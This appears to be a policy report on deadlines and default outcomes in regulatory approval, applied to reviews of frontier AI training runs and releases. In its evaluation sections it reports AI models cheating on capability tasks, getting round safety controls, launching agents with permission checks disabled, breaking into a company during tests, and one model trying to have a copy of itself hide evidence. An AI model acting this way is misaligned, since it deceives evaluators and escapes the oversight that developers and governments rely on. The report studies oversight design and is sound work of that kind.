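According to Shanghai Maritime University, a government's silence counts as acceptance of a SOLAS amendment only after several earlier steps. A technical subcommittee usually drafts the amendment. Its parent committee approves the text and normally adopts it at the next session, by a two-thirds majority of the governments present and voting. At least a third of the convention's members must attend. Governments then have at least a year to object, and the amendment takes effect six months after that period ends unless enough of them object. For most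 SOLAS amendments, that means more than a third of the member states, or states with at least half the world's merchant shipping by tonnage.

The earlier vote solves the problem in the last row of the table, because an amendment with only one supporter would never reach the stage where silence counts as acceptance. A joint lab could do the same by requiring a technical board to approve a training run by vote before the governments' objection period begins. Opponents might then concentrate on the earlier vote. In October 2025, IMO members voted 57 to 49 to delay by a year a decision on charging ships for their carbon emissions, so the objection period could not begin.

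Tacit acceptance is also easier for governments to tolerate because an amendment doesn't bind a state that objected to it. A joint lab can't offer the same protection. It could excuse an objecting member from paying for a training run, but that member would still be at risk if someone stole the model. Even in shipping, governments kept the requirement of explicit acceptance for amendments to SOLAS's first chapter, which contains its general provisions.

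### Dangerous nuclear experiments

The Euratom Treaty covers nuclear energy in the EU. Its *Article 34* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016) requires a country hosting "particularly dangerous experiments" to adopt extra health and safety measures, after obtaining the European Commission's opinion on them. If the experiments could affect other member states, the Commission must also give its assent.

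An opinion is weaker than an assent because Article 34 doesn't require the country to follow it. But the country must obtain the opinion before the experiment, so on a literal reading the Commission could delay the experiment by not giving one. Article 34 sets no deadline for an opinion or an assent, whereas Article 33 gives the Commission three months to make recommendations on draft national safety rules (*Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, 2016).

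The Commission answers on behalf of every country that might be affected, so individual neighbours don't have a veto. There is then no need to decide how to count absent governments, but a joint lab's members would have to trust one body to judge the risk for all of them.

The rule did little to restrain France in 1995, when it resumed nuclear weapons tests in the Pacific. France carried out the first two tests while the Commission was still considering whether Article 34 applied. In late October the Commission concluded that it did not. The EU's highest court ruled in 2005 that the treaty doesn't cover military uses of nuclear energy. A joint lab could face a similar problem if its data centre were in one member's territory, because that member might be able to start a training run while the others were still deciding whether the run needed their approval.

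### CoCom's deadlines

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on technology exports to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. If a company wanted to sell a computer on the embargo list to the Soviet Union, its government had to ask the other members for an exception. The members met weekly in Paris, and their decisions had to be unanimous. As in NATO, this meant only that no member dissented, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991).

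CoCom had a deadline for reviewing each proposed sale, but the sale wasn't automatically approved if the deadline passed. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes a target of 18 days for each request. If members hadn't decided by then, CoCom automatically rescheduled the case for two weeks later. After that, the government making the request could extend the deadline one week at a time, but it couldn't make the others answer.

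Members rejected few requests. In 1977 they turned down 31 of 1,087, and the United States objected in 30 of those cases. Another 176 were listed as pending. Some of these may have been recent, but long delays were common and most often came from the United States. Congress's auditors examined 76 requests from that year and found that the American delegation often couldn't explain why its government was taking so long. Some of the officials responsible didn't know that the deadlines existed.

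Some foreign governments and companies suspected that Washington was holding up their sales to help American competitors, while others blamed the delays on a cumbersome review involving several departments. The auditors' findings support the second explanation, but they don't rule out the first in individual cases.

Congress limited how long American exporters had to wait for allied governments. Under the Export Administration Act in the U.S. Code (2000), an exporter received its licence if a multilateral review had produced no answer within 40 days of the US government's own approval. The Commerce Secretary could prevent this by finding that the export would harm national security, but had to give Congress the reasons for the finding and the delay, and report again every 40 days. The law also set a deadline for other US agencies that the Commerce Department consulted. If an agency didn't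 reply within 20 days or ask for 20 more, the department treated it as having no objection.

The United States could set its own limit because CoCom had no treaty and its decisions weren't legally binding. Members could also go ahead after a refusal by claiming a national interest exception, which they did only about 12 times in 30 years. If each member of a joint lab kept a similar right to train a model alone, the other members would have less power to stall but would also lose control over the most contested runs.

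By 1985 CoCom also had different procedures for different computers, according to *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports* (Mann, 1985). Governments could license some low-end machines on their own and report the sales each month. Sales of computers that processed 28 to 48 million bits per second went through a 30-day review by the other members, with a presumption in favour of the sale if the buyer was acceptable. Above 48 million, every member had to agree to the sale.

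The middle category came closest to a no-objection deadline, but American officials disagreed about how it worked. The Defense Department believed that any member's objection would stop a sale. One Commerce Department official didn't know on what grounds a member could object or whether an objection was automatically a veto. A joint lab could similarly sort training runs by amount of computation, but its charter would need to specify what effect an objection has.

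The United States had looser controls on exports to its CoCom allies and used deemed approval for most such exports. The National Academies' *Glossary* describes a 1985 rule that treated them as licensed after 15 working days, or 30 if the government asked for more time, even if no official sent a document.

### Verizon's petition

The phone company Verizon asked the FCC to stop applying several regulations to its broadband services. By law, the petition would count as granted if the FCC didn't deny it in time. In March 2006, the commissioners' vote was tied, so the petition was granted by default, and Verizon got more than its supporters on the commission had voted for.

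The FCC normally has five members, but one seat was vacant. The other four split 2–2 on a draft order that would have granted part of Verizon's petition and refused the rest. The deadline then passed, and the FCC announced in a press release that the whole petition had taken effect.

Competing phone companies and New Jersey's advocate for utility customers argued in court that a tied vote should leave the existing rules in place, as it does in most bodies that decide by majority. The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument in *Sprint Nextel Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2007). The FCC had neither granted nor denied the petition, and Congress had already decided what should happen in that situation.

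The court also couldn't review whether the grant was reasonable. The challengers suggested treating the statement by the two commissioners who had supported the draft as the commission's reasoning, but two members couldn't speak for the commission, and those two hadn't wanted to grant the petition in full. The challengers warned that the FCC could avoid judicial review by deliberately letting deadlines pass. The court found no sign of such abuse and said the possibility followed from the law Congress had written. It acknowledged that it would have no power to review cases that split the commission evenly, which might be the hardest ones.

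On the day the D.C. Circuit denied the Verizon forbearance appeal, two senior House Democrats called for a law that would require written opinions and end approval by inaction (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Dingell, Markey on D.C. Circuit Court Decision to Deny Verizon Forbearance Appeal*, 2007).

Deemed approval also gave Verizon little reason to accept half of what it wanted if it expected a tie to give it everything. The two commissioners who voted against the draft had more reason to accept a partial grant, because it would have kept some of the rules. If the members of a joint lab's board split over security conditions for a training run, deemed approval could likewise let the run proceed without them.

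### The electricity-market rule

Congress later addressed this gap in court review for another agency, the energy regulator FERC. When an electric utility proposes new rates, they can take effect after 60 days unless FERC intervenes. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that it couldn't review rates that had taken effect after a 2–2 split at FERC, and said any remedy would have to come from Congress.

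In 2018 Congress passed a law under which, if FERC misses the deadline because its members are split 2–2 or because too few are in office to decide, the lapse counts as an order accepting the change. Each commissioner must then explain their views in writing. Opponents can ask FERC to reconsider and, if it remains deadlocked, go to court.

The first court test concerned PJM, which runs the power grid for about 50 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. PJM holds auctions in which power plants promise to supply electricity three years later. In December 2019, FERC voted 2–1 to require minimum prices for bids from many plants that received or could receive state subsidies. PJM proposed a much narrower rule on 30 July 2021. FERC's four commissioners split evenly, so the new rule took effect on 29 September and replaced the one a majority had adopted in 2019.

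The two supporters published an 86-page joint statement, and the two opponents each explained their objections. Power companies sued, arguing that a deadlocked commission couldn't have reasons of its own, so its approval had to be arbitrary. The Third Circuit disagreed in *PJM Power Providers Group v. FERC* (2023), because under that theory anyone could overturn a deadlocked approval just by suing. The court applied the same standard it would apply to a majority decision, considered all four commissioners' explanations, and upheld the rule because the supporters had given adequate reasons and evidence.

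Even though opponents lost, this result is much better for them than the Verizon result, because they could point to specific claims in the joint statement and argue that the evidence didn't support them. But the court was still deferential, and it ruled more than two years after the new rule took effect. By then, a joint lab would probably have finished its training run and might have released the model.

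The court saw no serious problem in relying on two commissioners' reasons, because two would be a majority if only three were voting. It didn't decide whether one commissioner's views could have the same effect if all the others had left office. A joint lab with many absent governments could face a similar question.

### Who could push a training run through?

The FCC and FERC cases show how a deadline can shift power from those who want to block a request to those who want to approve it. Because a lapse counted as approval, each request's supporters needed only to prevent a majority from rejecting it. The two commissioners opposing each request could have stopped it if a tie had counted as a refusal. An applicant could also benefit from filing while a seat was vacant, though nothing in the two rulings suggests that Verizon or PJM did so.

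The shift could be even larger in a lab whose members have unequal votes, such as the one in Forethought's draft treaty text. The United States would have 52% of the votes there and might be able to block a deployment by not voting. Suppose the members added a deadline, after which a deployment was approved unless two thirds of the votes had been cast to reject it. The United States could then push any deployment through by not voting, because the others would have only 48% of the votes, too few to reject it even if a simple majority were enough.

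An outvoted government might also have nowhere to challenge the result. American judges had a court system and a statute to apply, but a joint lab's charter would have to create a tribunal or name an existing one. Without an official decision, the tribunal could have no reasons to examine, the same problem the court faced in the Verizon case.

The charter could require every government to submit a written statement a week or two before the deadline, whereas FERC's commissioners had to give theirs only after the change had taken effect. Members could then answer a specific safety concern or agree on conditions before the training run began, and a government that had not sent a statement would have to explain its silence while the others could still act.

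## How much time does a review of a frontier model need?

Outside evaluators have usually had between a few days and three weeks to test a frontier model before its release, which is often too short. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends at least 20 business days, or four weeks, for most serious risks, which seems a sensible minimum for a substantially new model. Judging a developer's whole argument that its model is safe takes longer. Reviewing a training run is a different task, because there is no model to test yet.

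### How long outside tests have taken

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected published testing times with the help of an AI model and spot-checked them. Most of the recent figures come from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Apollo Research and SecureBio are independent groups that look for deceptive behaviour and biological risks.

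| Model | Evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks of work, four weeks of access |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK institute, Apollo | Less than a week each |
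| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

Developers often don't disclose testing times, so these cases may not be typical. Only GPT-5 reached the EU's figure of 20 business days. METR got access to the model on 10 July 2025, exactly that long before the release, and spent about three weeks on its evaluation.

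Testers may be getting less time with models. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some say they now get days instead of weeks. Several testers often share one connection to the model, which limits how many requests they can send, so even a two-week window may not allow two weeks' worth of testing.

Apollo received a first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and a second two days later. It gave no formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

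More time might have helped METR less with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on software tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust. It needed tasks that were harder to cheat on, because another week with the same tasks would probably have produced more cheating.

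### What evaluators do with the time

Automated capability tests can be quick to run, because a computer gives the model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers. Interpreting the scores takes longer. IFP, a think tank, explains that evaluators have to experiment with scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. They also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to find out whether the model failed because of its own limits or because the question was flawed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that in one test, an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's performance, so an evaluator without time to try different scaffolds could badly underestimate what a model can do.

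Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get harmful help from a model, depends on how much time those specialists have. CAISI's week with Opus 4.5 included at least two or three days of this red-teaming. Microsoft's red team spent several weeks on a version of GPT-5, with more than 70 experts, but Microsoft is not an independent tester because it is a major investor in OpenAI.

Evaluators can also check whether users can get around a model's safeguards. During the hold on Fable 5, CAISI tested the old and the new safeguards and, Anthropic says, agreed that both were extremely strong. The hold ended after 18 days, so a focused check like this can fit within a month. But government tests before launch had not prevented the Amazon jailbreak. Even with unlimited time, testers could not prove that a safeguard will always work.

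The slowest task is judging the developer's risk case, the argument that the evidence as a whole shows the model is safe enough. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6, which claimed, among other things, that the model would be very unlikely to succeed in hiding harmful goals from Anthropic's assessment. METR drew on Anthropic's published system card, outside research and its own measurements, so it needed the results of other tests before it could finish. Anthropic planned to publish its report on sabotage risks only after the launch, and a review that depends on such a report comes too late to inform the decision to release.

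The UK institute's tests provide other evidence for a risk case. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which a model works as a research assistant at an AI lab. The tests check whether the model sabotages safety research and whether it can tell a test from real use. A model that recognises a test might behave well only while it lasts, so evaluators can't rely on a good result alone.

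The developer can save evaluators time by answering questions only it can answer. For GPT-5, OpenAI filled in a checklist about the model and its training. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading. A law could require the developer to provide this information on the first day of a review.

A single deadline is a poor fit for these tasks. Four weeks could cover capability tests, red-teaming and a check of the safeguards if separate teams did them at the same time. A full judgment of the risk case would have to come later, or rely on work that began before the developer applied.

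### How fast models change

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 73 days after Opus 4.5, and Fable 5.1 84 days after Fable 5. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and started its restricted preview of GPT-5.6 in late June. At this pace, a 30-day review would take up more than a third of the time between releases. A 90-day review, like the one in the 2024 Senate bill, would still be running when the next model was ready.

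METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how much capability changes during a review. On its current set of tasks, METR estimates a time horizon of about four hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025. Its lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, seven months later, is about 11 hours. These estimates imply a doubling about every five months, or growth of about 15% in 30 days and 55% in 90. Anthropic's models improved faster over a shorter period, from just over five hours for Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6. At that rate, the time horizon would grow by about 40% in 30 days and almost triple in 90.

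These comparisons use only a few models, and the measurements are imprecise. METR first evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on an older set of tasks and estimated that its time horizon was between 75 and 350 minutes. An evaluator with a range that wide could easily miss a month of progress. Time horizons are also measured mainly on software tasks, so they are weak evidence about biological weapons risks.

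A model's capabilities can change clearly within a month. In May 2026, about a month after the launch of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the UK institute tested a newer version of the model. That version completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack involving an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The Decoder reports that no earlier model had solved the simulation, including the first version of Mythos. An approval should therefore name the exact version that evaluators tested and require a new check if later training changes the model substantially.

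Faster progress is a reason for reviews to be both quick and careful. A slow review delays a model that may soon be outdated, but each new model also differs more from the ones evaluators already understand. Reviewers can spend less time on small updates and more on models that are much more capable or trained in new ways.

### Why a training run needs a different clock

Developers seldom publish how long a training run takes, but its rough length is easy to calculate. Take a run of 10^27 operations, the level at which Forethought's draft treaty text would require approval. If a lab uses 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 useful operations a second, the run takes

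10^27 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15) = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

A 90-day review before the start would extend this to 206 days, unless the lab could apply while still preparing its data and code. A 30-day review would often fit within that preparation time.

Before a training run, reviewers can examine only the lab's plan. They can ask how much computation the lab will use, what it expects the model to be able to do, how it will protect the weights from theft, and which test results would make it stop. Security inspections can take a long time, but their results remain useful for later runs in the same data centre. Forecasts of the model's abilities are much less certain, and extra weeks improve them less than they would improve tests of a finished model. A short deadline is therefore less harmful for a training request than for a release, as long as reviewers can return during the run.

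METR's work on GPT-5 suggests how reviewers could judge a plan. METR assessed whether incremental development beyond GPT-5 could create certain serious risks, such as a model that automates AI research, and found this unlikely. It said developers should ideally make this kind of assessment before or during training. Three months later, METR judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a small enough step for the earlier conclusion to hold, partly because OpenAI had made no critical changes to the model's architecture or training incentives. That evaluation took two weeks instead of three. A joint lab's reviewers could use similar judgments to decide which later runs require only notice, as in drug trials.

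Once training ends, the lab may use the model internally while the release review is under way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs from internal use, the model worked around safety controls or started other AI agents with permission checks turned off. Anthropic believes the model was trying to complete its users' tasks, not pursue a goal of its own. Even so, a government that reviewed only the release would have had no say over this internal use.

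Testing also carries risks. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during safety tests, though no person had instructed them to. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo, argued that release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with harmful goals could already do damage during training or internal tests. He may be overstating this, since release still gives criminals access to a model. But a law that sets a deadline only for release would leave the developer to manage the risks that come before it.

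A long release review could also give a lab an advantage. If a 90-day review doesn't restrict internal use, the lab's own researchers get three more months with a model that nobody outside the lab can buy or study.

### Starting before the clock does

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training. Evaluators can test checkpoints while the run continues, so they don't have to start from nothing when the developer applies for release. In the 116-day example, they might test copies on days 40 and 80 and use the results to prepare better tests for the finished model. Apollo didn't have this preparation time with Opus 4.6.

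Anthropic tested several checkpoints of Opus 4.6, including versions without safeguards. Some were stronger on biological and chemical tasks and others on hacking or autonomous work, so the company based its assessment on the highest score any version achieved. This is more cautious than testing only the final version. But an early checkpoint may look harmless because its training isn't finished, and later training can add abilities or weaken safeguards, so evaluators still need to examine the final version.

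Evaluators could go further and work inside the lab all year, with continuous access to its models, logs and staff. METR thinks this is the only way to answer some questions. OpenAI had told METR about internal incidents, including a model's attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. If future models appear to misbehave less, they may be safer, or training may have taught them to avoid getting caught. METR says evaluators can't tell which from ordinary pre-release tests and need deep access to the company's internal systems.

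METR has tried reviews that aren't tied to model releases. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists two wider risk assessments, one from February to March 2026 and another from August to October. For future work, METR proposes to examine internal incidents, whether a developer's AI agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up research. These questions concern the whole company, so answering them every few months makes more sense than starting again with each model.

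Embedded evaluators need protection from the company that hosts them. OpenAI had the legal right to block METR conclusions about GPT-5.6 that depended on confidential information, although METR says it changed no conclusions because of OpenAI's review. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that evaluators who depend on voluntary access "have to stay on their good side".

A joint lab's charter could give evaluators a right of access and let them report to every member government. Governments would then have months of findings by the time the lab requested permission, and a member could not easily claim that it needed to start from the beginning. The charter should still let evaluators ask for more time if a late test reveals something new.

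### When evaluators receive too many models

Suppose five labs each submit a model every two months, for a total of 30 models a year. An evaluator that can finish two reviews a month will complete 24 a year, leaving six models unreviewed.

If the evaluator took models in the order they arrived, a model submitted after a year would wait three months for its review to start, because six others would be ahead of it. After two years, the wait would be six months, and a 30-day deadline wouldn't shorten it.

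Increasing capacity to 2.5 models a month wouldn't be enough, because labs don't submit models at regular intervals and some reviews take longer than others. In a simple mathematical model of a queue, where one team takes the models in turn and both arrivals and review times vary randomly, the average time from submission to a finished review is

1 ÷ (monthly capacity − monthly arrivals) months.

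If 2.5 models arrive each month, an evaluator that can finish three reviews a month will take two months per review on average, including the wait. Cutting the average to one month would require capacity for 3.5 reviews a month, and about 37% of reviews would still take longer than a month. Finishing 95% within a month would require capacity for about 5.5, more than twice the number of models that arrive. Real evaluators could do better by sharing work between teams or giving small updates a shorter check. But meeting a review deadline still requires some staff and computing power that will be idle in quiet months.

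CAISI has little spare capacity. It had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). That is a little more than one a month over the roughly two and a half years since the government created CAISI's predecessor. The comparison with the example is loose, because one assessment may take far more work than another. CAISI's agreements with developers, as NIST describes them, also cover evaluation after release, which uses some of the same people.

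Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. IFP puts CAISI's total funding at about $15 million, including part of a loan from a government technology fund. It estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for a limited version of its work and $84 million for all of it. An experienced technical employee costs the government about $350,000 a year with overheads, so the $10 million would pay for at most 28 of them, if CAISI spent nothing on computing power or anything else.

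A House committee approved a bill in June that would authorise $20 million a year. Representative Obernolte proposed raising this to $100 million and removing a cap on technical hires, but withdrew both amendments. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) quotes him as saying that it is not yet possible to know exactly how much CAISI needs. As the backlog example suggests, Congress could estimate this from the number of models it expects each month and the time each review takes, then add enough capacity for busy periods.

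Tests are also becoming more expensive. The evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios that a developer wanted a harder hacking test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the evaluators would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

CAISI has other problems besides money. By November 2026 the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026) reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

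Other institutions could do some of the review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and technical staff. An extra assessor adds time, as the paper acknowledges, but would probably add less if the centres tested models alongside the government.

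More money doesn't guarantee more time with a model. The UK institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, but it had only three working days with Opus 4.6. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that it had no pre-release access to Mythos 5.1. A law that gives evaluators four weeks to answer would therefore have to require developers to provide the model and enough computing capacity to test it at least four weeks before release.

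## What should happen when the deadline passes?

Besides treating silence as approval or refusal, the law can send a late request to higher officials, let a court set a new date, let the applicant appeal to another decision-maker, or charge the authority for being late. Governments have tried these four alternatives, and each can fail when the officials in charge prefer to wait. A joint lab would probably need a combination of them, plus a default for requests that are still undecided after that.

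### Escalation: US export licences

An American company that wants to sell sensitive technology abroad may need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. *Executive Order 12981* (Federal Register, 1995) requires Commerce to resolve each application, or refer it to the president, within 90 days. The steps for a disputed case total exactly 90 days.

| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
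|---|---|---|
| Commerce checks the application and sends it to other departments | 9 | 9 |
| The departments recommend approval or denial | 30 | 39 |
| The chair of an interagency committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department that disagrees appeals | 5 | 58 |
| Assistant secretaries vote | 11 | 69 |
| A department that lost the vote appeals | 5 | 74 |
| A cabinet-level board votes | 11 | 85 |
| A department that lost again appeals to the president | 5 | 90 |

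The order makes it hard for a department to stall quietly. A department that gives no reasoned recommendation within 30 days is treated as having no objection. The first two appeals must cite a legal basis, and the last two must come from the head of the department.

But these steps do little if Commerce itself holds up an application, because the other departments then have no decision to appeal. Commerce is also responsible for referring late cases to the president, who has no deadline for deciding them. The exporter can't refer a case itself, and the order gives it no right to sue.

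BIS says in its *Annual Report to Congress* that it took an average of 62 days to process an export licence application in 2025, well within the limit, but that average covers only the applications it finished. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a think tank's survey from early 2026, 56% of responding exporters reported average reviews of more than 180 days. The survey probably overstates the typical wait, because only 31 companies gave substantive answers, and most were large semiconductor firms that CSIS reached through trade associations. Both sources could be right if routine licences move quickly and sensitive ones don't. In another industry survey, the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), companies reported applications that had been pending for one to two years.

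A heavier workload doesn't explain the slowdown. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, compared with nearly 38,000 in fiscal 2023, when the average processing time was 38 days. Staff losses may have contributed. Some evidence also suggests deliberate holds. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025), a semiconductor trade group told its members in February 2025 that licensing officers had put some applications on "hold" while the new leadership reviewed them, even though the officers knew the legal time limits. The group had heard that there was no formal hold. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* later reported that officers had been told to suspend all licence processing, and that the pause lasted months. Several exporters told CSIS that applications for sales to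 China seemed to be stuck at the final stage, waiting for guidance from BIS leaders.

BIS's leaders may have had a defensible reason for wanting stricter reviews. The bureau says it stopped "rubber-stamping" applications, and it granted only 16 new licences for blacklisted companies in the last nine months of 2025. But BIS could have been stricter and still refused applications within 90 days, with reasons. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cites reports that applications were instead being held indefinitely.

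The *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026*, a U.S. House bill from April, would require Commerce to explain the delay to any applicant still waiting after 120 days and to report to Congress every quarter on how many applications were on hold. The bill says only that Commerce "should" decide within 90 days, which is weaker than the existing order, and it adds no consequence for being late.

The main lesson for a joint lab is that escalation has to start automatically, because if a request moves up only when an official forwards it, that official can stop it.

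### A date set by a court: US environmental reviews

Before a US agency approves a project such as a mine, it usually has to study the environmental effects. Since 2023 it has had two years to complete a full impact statement and one year for a shorter assessment. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, the project's sponsor can go to court if the agency misses the deadline. The court then sets a new one, normally no more than 90 days away. The missed deadline doesn't give the sponsor a permit, so the public is still protected by a finished review.

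Signal Peak Energy, which wanted to expand a coal mine in Montana, brought one of the first cases. It argued that the government had to finish its impact statement by 2 December 2024, but the government's schedule ran until May 2026. In August 2024, in *Signal Peak Energy, LLC v. Haaland*, Judge Tanya Chutkan found the suit premature because the deadline had not passed. She thought the government was unlikely to finish in time, but it could still do so, or it could extend the deadline, which the law lets an agency do after consulting the sponsor.

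Chutkan also refused to let conservation groups join the case. They feared that a court-ordered rush would produce a careless review. She considered that fear too speculative but accepted their written arguments. The Interior Department approved the expansion in June 2025, almost a year ahead of the old schedule, probably more because of the change of administration than because of the deadline.

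Agencies reported missing 155 of these deadlines in the first two years, according to the Council on Environmental Quality (2025), the White House office that coordinates the reviews. All but two were for shorter assessments. Agencies reported voluntarily, so the true number may be higher. Applicants caused some of the delay. In one case the council lists, the Army Corps of Engineers sent its conditions for a New Jersey highway project one day after the deadline, then waited seven weeks for the highway authority to reply.

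The median time to complete a full environmental impact statement fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 years in 2024, but most of that improvement came before 2023. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) says it was too early to measure the effect of the new deadline.

These rules may soon change. On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed a large permitting law (White House, *President Trump Signs Landmark Permitting Reform to Cut Energy Bills*, 2026). The version senators introduced in September (U.S. Senate, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, 2026) has sections on timely federal reviews and unreasonable permitting delays.

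Suing over a missed deadline would often be too slow for AI. If a judge took 60 days to rule and then gave the authority another 90, a lab would wait 150 days past the original deadline, which is longer than the 116-day training run in the earlier example. An AI law could save some time by letting the lab sue as soon as the authority's own schedule showed that the decision would be late.

### Appeal to another decision-maker: English planning

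In England, a local council normally has eight weeks to decide on a planning application, or 13 weeks for a major development. If it misses the deadline, the applicant can appeal as though the council had refused. A planning inspector, acting for the national government, then takes over the case and can grant permission. The inspector can also order the council to pay the applicant's costs if it had no good reason for the delay.

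Unlike a court-set date, this gives the applicant a decision from someone who knows the subject. But an appeal takes months, and the council may be close to saying yes, so applicants usually agree to wait. In recent years councils have decided only about a fifth of major applications within 13 weeks, but around nine in ten within either 13 weeks or a longer period that the applicant accepted. As with CFIUS refilings, the official figures make the system look more punctual than it is.

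An appeal body for AI would need people who can judge safety tests, and very few are available, so it would probably have to rely on the first evaluators' results. That would be fine if the evaluators had finished and a government was holding up the request, but if the evaluators were late, the appeal body would have little evidence to judge.

### Penalties: US nuclear licensing

In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to adopt fixed deadlines, including 18 months for a decision on a new reactor. The NRC charges companies by the hour for reviewing their applications. The order would enforce the deadlines by capping those fees, so if the NRC ran late, it would have to finish the review at its own expense.

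The order gave the NRC until November 2026 to issue final rules, so there is almost no evidence yet of how the fee caps work. The NRC has already sped up for other reasons, possibly political pressure. It finished its safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in December 2025, about 18 months after accepting the application and well ahead of its original schedule.

If the authority is late because it lacks staff, a fee cap takes away money it needs to catch up. A cap also won't hurry an authority that cares more about the outcome than the fee. A joint lab could instead charge the member whose silence caused the delay. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for each chip, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day. A bill of that size might get even a large government to respond, but it could also frighten a small one into approving a run it had real doubts about.

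### When is it better to let a request proceed?

Any of these methods can also run out of time, so the law still needs a default. A simple model shows what the choice of default depends on.

Suppose the deadline has passed and the authority needs *D* more days to reach the right decision. Let *p* be the chance that the request is unsafe, *H* the harm if an unsafe request proceeds, and *d* the daily cost of holding up a safe one. Letting the request proceed has an expected cost of *pH*. Waiting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*dD*, because the delay is a loss only if the request turns out to be safe. Proceeding is better when

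*pH* < (1 − *p*)*dD*, which is the same as *p* < *dD* ÷ (*H* + *dD*).

Suppose a delay costs $1 million a day and lasts 30 days, for a total of $30 million. If an unsafe request would do $10 billion of harm, the authority should let the request proceed only if the chance that it is unsafe is below $30 million ÷ $10.03 billion, or about 0.3%. If the harm would be $200 million, the limit rises to $30 million ÷ $230 million, or about 13%.

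The limit depends heavily on whether a decision can be reversed, because *H* should count only the harm that nobody could prevent after the activity had started. If officials could stop a $10 billion disaster early enough to avoid 98% of the damage, *H* would fall to $200 million, and the limit would rise from 0.3% to 13%.

The limits also depend on the length of the delay. They would fall to about 0.1% and 5% if a higher body could settle the case in 10 days, because the lab would lose less by waiting, and rise to about 3.5% and 65% if a government planned to stall for a year. Quick escalation therefore makes a cautious default easier to justify.

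### What the model leaves out

Reviews of difficult requests are more likely to miss the deadline. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 requests, 10 are unsafe. The evaluators finish reviewing 90% of the safe ones in time but only half of the unsafe ones, which take more work. That leaves 99 safe and five unsafe requests undecided, so an undecided request has a 4.8% chance of being unsafe, almost five times the overall rate of 1%.

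If the evaluators have finished and found no problem, and the deadline passes because a government hasn't voted, the delay gives no information about the danger, and the chance that the request is unsafe may be well under 1%. So the default should depend partly on whether the evaluators or a government are late.

People also change their behaviour once they know the default. If a missed deadline means approval, a lab may file when the evaluators are busiest, and officials may deny applications to prevent automatic approval. If it means denial, officials have less reason to hurry. The drug and chemicals evidence gives some support to both worries. The default can therefore worsen the risk or the delay, both of which the formula treats as fixed.

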